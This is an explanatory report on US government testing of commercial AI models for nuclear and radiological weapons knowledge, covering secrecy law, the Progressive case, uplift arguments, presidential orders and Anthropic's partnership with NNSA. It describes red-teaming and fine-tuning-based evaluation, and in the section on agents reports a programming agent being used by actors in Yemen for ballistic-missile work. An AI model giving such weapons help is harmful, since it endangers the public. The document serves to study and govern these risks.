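# Classified testing of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge at the US national laboratories

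## Nuclear secrecy and the laboratories that keep it

Since 2024 the United States government has tested commercial AI models in secure facilities to find out whether the models reveal information useful for nuclear or radiological weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), and DOE's national laboratories carry out the tests. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was taking part by November 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agencies have published almost none of the results, largely because of secrecy laws that are decades older than the AI industry.

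Three terms recur in accounts of this testing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce the harm its makers want to prevent. Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of achieving something harmful, compared with using the other tools that person has.

### The department, the agency and the laboratories

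DOE is a cabinet department whose work ranges from power grids to basic physics. It also owns the American nuclear weapons complex and administers nuclear secrecy for the whole government. NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency within DOE. In testimony to a House subcommittee on its 2026 budget, NNSA listed its duties as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, powering the Navy's nuclear fleet, keeping nuclear weapons from foreign states and terrorists, and responding to nuclear emergencies.

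The Congressional Research Service counts eight NNSA sites in seven states. Four are production plants, one is the former test site in Nevada, and three are the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive in each weapon. Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers the non-nuclear parts. Since the country stopped underground nuclear tests in the 1990s, the laboratories have kept the stockpile reliable through computer modelling and non-nuclear experiments. The Department of Energy calls this programme stockpile stewardship on its *Nuclear Security* page.

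The Department of Energy's *AI* page of June 2025 gives NNSA the lead, on behalf of the whole government, in testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. This is unsurprising, because the people who design and maintain warheads at its laboratories are among the few who can recognise a correct answer about one. Unlike most people, they are also legally allowed to read such an answer.

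### Restricted Data

Congress created a category of secret called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept the category when it replaced that Act in 1954. Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Under the U.S. Code, officials can remove data from the category only if they decide that publication would carry no "undue risk" to the common defence and security.

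The definition of Restricted Data depends only on subject matter, not on who produced the data, where, or for whom. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an essay by Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers on AI and law, explains that most information becomes secret only when an official acts to make it so, while Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

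Read literally, the definition would cover much of any reactor engineering course. DOE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), narrow it. New information counts as Restricted Data only if it falls under one of the three subjects and its release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk. DOE's Director of Classification makes that judgement, considering, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would significantly help another state or terrorists, and whether publication would benefit the public. The director cannot classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy. Until the director decides, however, new information that fits the definition counts as secret.

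The rules also list which information is presumed secret and which is presumed open. The first list includes detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. The second includes basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of production processes. Within a single topic, general information is therefore often open while the details are secret. DOE's classification guides give the exact boundary, but the rules restrict even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know. An AI company without that access cannot look up which answers its model should withhold.

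Ordinary government secrets, which the rules call National Security Information, have the same Confidential, Secret and Top Secret levels as Restricted Data, but the two systems work differently. National Security Information is protected under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526, which a president can replace. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an official must decide to protect it. Many of these secrets lapse automatically on a set date or event. Restricted Data never lapses automatically, and a new order cannot abolish the category because it is set by statute. A member of the public who is refused an ordinary secret can eventually appeal to an interagency panel, but that panel cannot review Restricted Data, for which DOE makes the final decision.

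DOE may classify information that a private person generated without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, in writing, and neither may delegate it. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details. This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was secret all along, because if the statute had already made it secret, it is hard to see what the Secretary's decision adds. Sensitive information that a private author happens to discover is presumed secret even though DOE has not ruled on it.

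Title 42 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from seeing Restricted Data until investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the government has found that access will not endanger the common defence and security. The federal personnel office normally investigates, the FBI takes certain sensitive cases, and DOE may accept a clearance that another agency has already granted. Contractors, including those that run the laboratories, must agree in writing to keep the data from anyone who has not been cleared. The Defense Department applies its own standards to its own staff. DOE also requires training before access and refresher briefings afterwards. Only specialists who have completed this process are cleared experts, so a nuclear physicist at an AI company who has not completed it is legally an outsider.

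### Assembled facts and official silence

Rules on combining unclassified information also affect what cleared experts can do with an AI model's answers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, two or more unclassified facts can form a classified statement when someone joins them in a particular way, which DOE calls classification by association. A large body of unclassified items can also become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness, which is classification by compilation. For example, a thousand published measurements may be harmless when scattered across many sources but valuable in a single list, because someone has already found them and discarded the wrong ones.

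Officials often mark a secret document paragraph by paragraph to show readers which parts are sensitive. They never do this for a document that is secret by compilation, because no single paragraph contains the secret. A rule that looks only for forbidden facts cannot catch such a document either, so a reviewer has to judge it as a whole.

Under the other rule, a cleared person who reads leaked information in a newspaper must not confirm or expand on its classification status or technical accuracy. The information may still be Restricted Data, because a leak does not declassify anything. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a forbidden comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm that it is secret or correct. Cleared staff may read openly published material, collect it and send it to each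 other. They may not write "this is right" in a margin and leave the page in an unclassified file. They also may not assemble a collection of only the items that contain secrets, because the selection would identify the secrets.

Denials can also reveal secrets. If an official denied false claims about a weapon but declined to discuss true ones, an attentive listener would soon learn that a refusal suggests the claim is true. The Department of Energy bulletin warns about this and advises staff to answer every question in a sensitive area by saying that they do not comment on this type of information. Staff whose job includes public speaking may still discuss facts that they know to be unclassified, and DOE can make exceptions for reasons such as public health. Intentionally confirming a secret can bring penalties up to criminal prosecution.

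### The Progressive case

A court has considered once, in 1979, whether the government can enforce born secrecy against someone who never had access to its files. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He used published sources and interviews, some of them with DOE employees. On 27 February the managing editor sent DOE a copy and asked the department to check its technical accuracy. DOE replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

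It relied on two parts of the Atomic Energy Act. One makes it a crime for anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The other lets the government ask a court to stop such a disclosure before it happens.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government disputed this, and argued that even where the individual facts were public, the danger lay in setting out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge sided with the government (Warren, 1979). He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant information from irrelevant and asking the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself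 guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid unworkable approaches and move faster.

Warren based the decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a court could later correct an order that wrongly silenced a magazine, but nobody could undo a mistake that contributed to a nuclear war. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before, and he was plainly uncomfortable doing so. He first offered both sides mediation by a panel of five, then on 26 March issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a full trial.

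That trial never took place. The magazine asked the court to reconsider. The later opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, describes a stronger version of the magazine's argument, that articles published since March had made the key concepts public and so the order no longer protected anything. Independent experts had argued that Morland's article contained no secrets. The government eventually dropped the case, and the article ran in the November 1979 issue, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

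The case left only one trial judge's temporary order, which binds no other court. No appeals court ruled on whether born secrecy is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of the press. Warren did not have to decide the question that makes the case famous, whether a text made entirely of published facts can be Restricted Data, because he found that parts of the article were new to the public. By suing, the government also told the world that the article contained genuine secrets, which is the kind of confirmation the "no comment" policy exists to avoid.

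### A model trained on public text

A language model learns from an enormous amount of published writing and answers questions by combining what it has learned. It could therefore produce Restricted Data that nobody leaked, as the government accused Morland of doing. The judge thought the public facts were of limited use to a reader without Morland's skill in selecting among them. A model could do the selecting for someone who lacks that skill, which is the kind of uplift the government's testers would want to detect.

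Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act probably covers such output. A model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, they write, even if all the information came from public sources. In their view, perhaps only the outputs could be born secret when a company keeps a model on its own servers, because it can filter what users receive. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can run it without the filter. The weights themselves might then be Restricted Data, and nobody could recall them.

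Zhang and Henderson's argument is an analogy from the *Progressive* case, which settled little, and it has weak points. The offence requires a reason to believe that the data will do harm. Morland knew what he had written, but a developer does not know in advance what a model will answer to each of millions of users. Zhang and Henderson reply that the court in *Progressive* treated this condition as more or less met once the information proved dangerous, and that companies have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their own models. If they are right, developers would be discouraged from giving such warnings, because the most candid would be the most exposed to liability. Another difficulty is that DOE's procedure for private information calls for a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, which is workable for a magazine article but hard to imagine for a stream of chatbot replies.

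The two authors want the government to publish thresholds and guidance so that smaller developers do not depend on private conversations with officials. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

A more immediate problem for a developer that wants to stay within the law is that a model's fluent answer about a weapon may be accurate, harmlessly general or wrong. Only a cleared expert can tell which, and the same secrecy rules limit what that expert may tell the company.

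## Whether an AI model could help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon

A correct answer about a warhead is dangerous only if it brings someone closer to having one. This uplift depends on who is asking as well as on the model. For example, a weapons laboratory in a nuclear-armed state would learn nothing from a textbook account of fission, while a lone extremist probably couldn't make use of even an excellent account.

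"Nuclear risk" also covers several different threats. For a conference in April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a research institute in California, drew up separate questions about states that want a nuclear weapon and about non-state groups. Such a group might try to make a crude nuclear explosive, acquire a radiological device, sabotage a nuclear facility, or trick a nuclear-armed government into using its own weapons. The center asked whether AI had lowered the technical barriers in each case, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

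### Material, design and manufacture

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divides a weapons programme into five stages, from research to delivery. Three steps are enough to follow most of the argument about AI: obtaining fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the explosion), working out a design, and making and assembling the parts so that the finished weapon behaves as the design predicts.

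A government can make weapons-usable uranium or plutonium in large plants that inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of detecting. A terrorist group cannot realistically build such plants, so it would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI cannot produce these materials, though it might help a buyer disguise purchases or help engineers run a plant more efficiently.

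A language model looks most useful for design, which is largely reading and calculation. Manufacturing depends more on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A model can suggest what to check when a part comes out wrong, but it learned from text, which leaves out much of what an experienced machinist knows.

Experts who grade a model's answers are therefore testing how much it can help with design and with the parts of the other two steps that people can explain in words. How much that help matters depends on how hard design is without AI.

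### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore studied a similar question with people in the spring of 1964, when it asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", the next to get nuclear weapons, after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Historians still know little about why the laboratory's managers approved the project. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents.

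David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois and held one-year posts at the laboratory. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a permanent job there. The laboratory had planned for the project to last one year, but it ran for three and took about three person-years of work.

Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, a handful of which would give a small nation significant influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified, including reports in Livermore's library, and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could not consult classified information, but they needed security clearances because their own design would be classified from the moment they created it.

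A committee at the laboratory supervised them and communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert who winced at a mistake would have revealed that it was one.

Dobson and Selden finished their draft in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. Insiders judged the work. Two reviewers wrote a critique, and Frank told the two designers after their final briefing at Livermore that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, and the drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The designers considered it credible without a test explosion, but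 they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

After three years of study they had a working design, but they could not be sure it would work until Frank told them. Someone relying on a chatbot's answer would be in a worse position because they would not have done the calculations.

An appendix on costs explains why the result did not lead to dozens of new nuclear powers. The main expense for the imaginary country was the plutonium. The report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time, and that running them would take $10 million a year and several hundred staff, compared with the three people who had produced the design.

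The experiment is good evidence that, for able physicists, published knowledge was already enough in the 1960s. It also weakens the objection that a model never trained on secrets has none to reveal. But it was a single trial, and nobody built the device. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers, and they reported "possible security leak[s]" both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Government reviewers have blacked out what those were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three worked from open sources alone. The experiment may also have made the task look harder than it was, because the physicists picked a harder design than they needed, partly because it was more interesting.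 The critique observed that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

Reviewers at the Department of Energy also withheld the bibliography, although the publications it listed were public. The reason was presumably classification by compilation, in which a collection of unclassified items is classified because of what they reveal together.

### What perfecting one step is worth

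Suppose a group has a chance *m* of getting the material, *p* of producing a working design and *b* of building it. Its chance of ending up with a weapon is *m* × *p* × *b*. A model that helped only with design could at most make that step certain, which would raise the group's chance to *m* × *b*, an increase by a factor of 1/*p*.

A perfect design assistant doubles the group's chances if *p* is 0.5 and multiplies them by 20 if *p* is 0.05. If *m* is 1 in 100 and *b* is 1 in 2, the first group's chances rise from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200, and the second's from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200. Both end at 1 in 200 because design advice can't improve the odds of the other two steps. The same model can therefore make a group 20 times more likely to succeed and still leave success very unlikely.

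All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has published a defensible value for *p*, and it surely differs enormously between groups. It was evidently high for Dobson and Selden, so a perfect assistant would have saved them time but added little to their chances. It would have been lower for three random people from a physics department, and close to zero for three random members of the public. Much of the dispute about AI and nuclear weapons is about *p*, often between people who have different groups in mind.

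The steps are not independent either. A state that can make plutonium can usually also find good physicists and machinists, while a group that cannot design a weapon probably cannot build one. Multiplication still works if each probability is conditional on success at the step before, but then changing one can change the others. For example, a better designer might choose a weapon that is easier to make. The formula also leaves out how many groups try. If using a model convinces ten governments that they could build a bomb, the number of attempts goes up even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

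A model could also help with more than design. If it multiplied each of the three chances by 1.5, the total would rise by a factor of about 3.4, while perfect design advice would only double the total for a group whose *p* is 0.5. People disagree both about the size of *p* and about whether a model could raise the other two chances.

### The case that material is the barrier

Sceptics think that *p* is already high for anyone who matters, or that the other steps are so hard that *p* makes little difference. The science is eighty years old, and Bajema and Zarka call it "rather simple and well documented". Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, similarly think that although a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, one might manage to build a crude device from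 information already in public. If so, the guards around the nuclear material keep terrorists from building a bomb.

Bajema and Zarka also surveyed specialists, most of them in the United States and allied countries. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions. Most agreed that specialised models trained on good technical data could help with simulation and design, and they rated general-purpose chatbots a modest aid. Bajema and Zarka sum up the responses by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it most helps people who already have expertise and money. Many of the experts they interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. In the formula's terms, *p* and *b* are low together, so perfecting *p* achieves little.

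According to that study, established nuclear powers have limited use for AI's help because they have already optimised their designs, while a country new to nuclear weapons could use AI to sort through a large technical literature or refine a rough design. Together with the finding about expertise and money, this suggests that an industrially capable state without a bomb would benefit most.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats AI as one of several factors that make such weapons easier for countries to acquire, like having more physics PhDs, and notes that nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because physics PhDs were enough to design a weapon in the Nth Country Experiment.

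The survey is also limited because it collected opinions rather than having participants attempt tasks with a model. Part of the study's case is that public models in 2025 often gave plausible but false answers that only an expert would catch. This is weak support because models improve every few months. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if AI can direct capable robots, or if general models come to match human knowledge in every field.

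### States, hidden programmes and better models

The sceptics' argument is strongest for terrorists, who would have to steal nuclear material. A state has to make its material, which means solving a long series of engineering problems, so lack of knowledge is part of what makes material hard to get. Some of Bajema and Zarka's own respondents thought AI might help to optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, although they expected scarce data and the complexity of the work to limit that help.

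In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) first consider how AI could help states build nuclear weapons. They expect language models to weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier by guiding less experienced staff through work that used to need a highly experienced person. They also think this could happen without anyone intending it. No company will build a specialised weapons-design model, because there is no market for one, but companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science, which also makes them better at weapons-related problems. In their worst case, frontier models rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

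The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has objected that states often fail to absorb new technology, and that weak institutions and missing skills slowed many past nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog answer that earlier technologies were specialised hardware, while general-purpose AI is a commercial product that people in most countries already know how to use. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison is limited because flying a racing drone is much closer to flying a military one than using a chatbot is to running an enrichment plant.

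Their main concern is concealment. A country caught early may face sanctions or air strikes, so a clandestine programme has to stay hidden as well as succeed technically. If AI and modern machine tools let it manage with fewer specialists and smaller workshops, it is more likely to stay hidden. That adds a fourth factor to the formula, one that a test of weapon-design answers would not measure.

Allison and Herzog define a "Relative Advantage Index", RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time *t* and *D* is the world's ability to detect. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 today, so the index starts at −30, which reflects their view that detectors are comfortably ahead. They assume *P* grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, while *D* rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve inspections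 only after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If *P* grows fast enough, the index turns positive and it becomes reasonable for a proliferator to risk a secret programme.

Allison and Herzog chose the values themselves, and they describe the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AI will help proliferators, so it cannot be used as evidence that AI will do so. It does illustrate the difference in pace between commercial software and international inspection. Allison and Herzog also acknowledge that AI may greatly improve detection, for instance by searching satellite images and trade records.

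### Radiological devices and attacks on facilities

A radiological device needs no chain reaction, so the design step that matters so much for a bomb hardly applies. The main obstacles are obtaining strong radioactive material and surviving contact with it. Because *p* is already near 1, a model's knowledge of weapon physics adds almost nothing, and any uplift would have to come from help with theft or planning. This is the least studied part of the subject. Lackner and Kara note that the same concerns apply to sites holding highly radioactive sources, but exclude those sites to keep their project manageable.

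Nuclear facilities have had more attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, held workshops with the Vienna Center in 2025 on whether frontier models could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that AI may speed up existing threats more than it creates new ones. Nuclear sites have several independent layers of physical and digital protection, which rely partly on attackers not knowing how a particular site works. But civilian nuclear operators publish a great deal of information, for example in licence applications and environmental reviews. This caused little concern when an attacker would have had to request the documents and read thousands of pages, but a model can read them in minutes.

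Lackner and Kara, drawing on the same discussions, divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The participants expected AI to help most with choosing and planning, where gathering and comparing information is useful. An attacker would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous sites. Some participants doubted that even the help with planning was new, since software has sifted large bodies of data for years.

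The two papers agree, but they are not independent findings, because both came from workshops funded by the Frontier Model Forum. Both conclude that much of the remedy lies with the nuclear industry. Lackner and Kara write that the burden will fall "disproportionately" on nuclear security specialists, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests it may make more sense to stress-test facilities than to concentrate on what models can do. This conclusion is convenient for AI companies, but the reasoning behind it is decent, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and better locks work against every attacker, whatever software they use.

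GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) gives some support to the idea of AI as an accelerant. Staff at GAO, the congressional audit office, obtained feasible plans for conventional attacks, some of them on the electrical grid, from four widely used chatbots. The result does not automatically apply to guarded nuclear sites, which are much harder targets than grid equipment.

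Neither workshop paper covers weapon design. The organisers left it out because their experts said that progress on it would require deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. Their finding that AI mostly accelerates old threats is therefore about theft and sabotage, and is not evidence that a model would be useless to a bomb designer. The government's cleared experts are better placed to judge whether a model could help with design.

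### Agents

Most of this debate is about chatbots, which answer questions and leave the user to act. By 2026 the leading models also work as agents that write and run software, search the internet and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In principle, an agent could do some of the work that a small programme would otherwise need engineers for, such as running simulations and not just explaining them.

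The closest thing to a real case involves missiles. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026), a newsletter article, describes a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse of its models. According to Elgan, people in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on missiles, including a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Elgan infers that they were the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. Missile engineering is different from warhead design, and the account does not establish how much the agent contributed or whether any missile flew. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that serious weapons programmes will stick to older methods.

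Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much an AI agent improves anyone's chances at any step towards a nuclear weapon. Some recent work on AI and terrorism also leaves out nuclear weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, studies how a cyber, biological or chemical attack might come about and makes nine predictions. Leaving out nuclear attacks fits the view that the difficulty of getting fissile material keeps terrorists from building a bomb, but it does not settle whether AI could help a state build one.

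The conference for which the James Martin Center prepared its questions produced a set of principles in June 2026. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess new capabilities before release and to recognise when these lower the practical barriers to proliferation. In an accompanying article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) concede that developers cannot do this alone. A company may be the first to notice that its model has become good at an area of physics, but it takes a weapons expert to judge whether a lack of that knowledge was keeping anyone from building a weapon.

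## The orders and agreements behind the testing

NNSA tests AI models partly because presidents have told it to and partly because its older duties, such as keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, cover the subject. Companies take part voluntarily, and no federal law appears to require them to submit models for this testing.

Since the first tests in 2024, the government has revoked one of the two documents that assigned the work, replaced the other, and broken publicly with the only company known to be taking part.

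### The 2023 order and the split with Commerce

President Biden gave DOE its first formal instructions on the subject in Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023. The order gave DOE 270 days to draw up a plan for tools and testbeds (computing environments for experiments) to evaluate AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that amounted to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or that threatened energy security and critical infrastructure. DOE also had to develop guardrails against those risks.

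The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their own red teaming. This requirement did little to address nuclear risk. It was much weaker than a duty to hand over a model, and a company that had no experts with security clearances would have had little of value to report about nuclear weapons.

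The Commerce Department was meanwhile setting up its own AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute and later CAISI, so the two departments had to divide the work. In an agreement signed in the summer of 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) said it intended to lead both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, before and after a model's release. It would perform evaluations for chemical and biological threats but not lead them. It also offered Commerce access to its supercomputers and, for people with a clearance and a need to know, to classified cloud systems. Because the agreement describes what each side "intends" to do, it is closer to a division of responsibilities than to a contract.

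### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden gave much more detailed instructions on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as NSM-25. He made the Commerce centre the government's main contact with AI companies and put it in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. DOE would lead testing for nuclear risk, even when that testing was unclassified. This makes sense given the rules on compilation, since a well-chosen list of unclassified questions could reveal which facts matter to a weapon designer.

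DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had three deadlines. The memorandum expresses them as a number of days, which give these dates:

| Deadline | DOE's task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the capability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Use that capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it |
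| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly | Send the President an assessment of the results |

The first task was mostly to build infrastructure. NNSA needed facilities that could run both unclassified and classified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It was to create and regularly update automated tests, and build an interface through which human experts could question a model. It also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and safely, including government models, company models and models with publicly available weights. Biden told DOE only to "seek to develop" this capability for nuclear risks, whereas he told the National Security Agency to "develop" a similar one for cyber risks.

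For the second task, NNSA had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve their performance. Testing only the unmodified version could understate the danger, because anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can train it further.

In its assessment for the President, DOE was to summarise each evaluation from the past year and comment on whether the testing methods were good enough. It also had to recommend any corrective action, including any needed to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. This was the only mention in the nuclear testing instructions of a law that binds companies. The Act may forbid a developer from releasing a model that reveals weapons secrets, as Zhang and Henderson argue, but it does not require the developer to have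 the model checked.

The memorandum called for a report to the President but did not provide for a public version. DOE also had to share its results with the Commerce centre within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously endanger public safety, the Commerce centre was to be the main channel for telling the developer. Under this arrangement, NNSA would normally report a serious nuclear finding to the company through Commerce, although it was already dealing with Anthropic directly.

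In November 2024 the Commerce centre set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to coordinate the agencies. The centre chaired it, and its members included DOE, ten DOE national laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to share specialists and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint red teaming. This allowed other agencies to use the laboratories' scientists for work outside the nuclear field, while DOE continued to lead on nuclear risk.

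### What "voluntary" means

Biden described both the unclassified and the classified tests as voluntary. DOE had 30 days to evaluate a model, but that period began only once NNSA had the model in a suitably secure setting, so DOE had no deadline to meet if the developer chose not to supply it.

NNSA can download and examine a model with public weights without asking its developer. To examine a closed model, it needs the company's agreement or some other lawful access.

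Companies had both safety and commercial reasons to agree. NNSA can give them guidance on dangerous answers that they cannot legally look up. Axios noted in November 2024 that developers were racing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to intelligence agencies. Anthropic believed that the NNSA project was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment and that it could lead to similar work with other agencies. A successful trial inside a nuclear laboratory is good advertising for a company that wants to sell to intelligence agencies. The commercial motive does not make the safety motive insincere, but it helps explain why a voluntary system worked.

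### Anthropic's agreement with NNSA

Anthropic has given slightly different dates for the start of the partnership. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a "formal partnership" with NNSA since February 2024. A year earlier, when it announced its part in a DOE event for scientists, Anthropic wrote that it first worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment in April 2024. Axios, relying on the company, also dates the start of red teaming to April.

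Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and began testing two months later. Anthropic words this more loosely, however, and dates the partnership itself to April in its August 2025 account of the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA to recognise worrying conversations.

NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, after Anthropic had released it to the public in March 2024. By November, NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot programme due to run through February 2025. That model had come out in June, and the published account does not show that NNSA received it before its release.

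The public learned of the project on 14 November 2024, three weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that testing for nuclear and radiological outputs was a "national security imperative". Anthropic did not disclose the findings but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

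NNSA evidently did not need detailed presidential instructions to make an agreement with a willing company. It started testing Claude six months before the memorandum directed it to develop a testing capability, and before the 270-day deadline for DOE's plan under the 2023 order. The memorandum added deadlines, a yearly report and the expectation that NNSA would test models routinely.

The testing continued after the pilot. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that evaluations were ongoing, and the Opus 4.6 system card still described the partnership in the present tense in February 2026. According to the card, Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, and NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. If NNSA stopped testing Claude, Anthropic would therefore have no internal programme to replace that testing.

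Neither side appears to have published the text of the agreement. Outsiders cannot tell how long it was meant to last, how much notice either side must give to end it, or whether it promises NNSA access to each new model before release.

### Other developers

No other company appears to have announced an arrangement with NNSA to test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge. Unannounced arrangements could exist, since Anthropic's partnership ran for about nine months before it became public.

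In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the Commerce centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. They were for research on capabilities and safety risks in general, and Biden's memorandum soon afterwards assigned nuclear risk to DOE. An OpenAI model tested by the Commerce centre would therefore not necessarily have been tested by NNSA.

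AI companies also supply the national laboratories with research tools. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the laboratories on scientific uses of AI. At Livermore, for example, Anthropic expected Claude to help staff analyse data and generate hypotheses. This research use is separate from testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, even when a warhead designer writes code with a chatbot that runs at a weapons laboratory.

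The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, brings developers together in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* to agree on threats, evaluations and safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic promised to share its classifier approach there so that other companies could work with NNSA in the same way. The offer is useful, but it isn't evidence that any company has accepted it.

### What survived the change of administration

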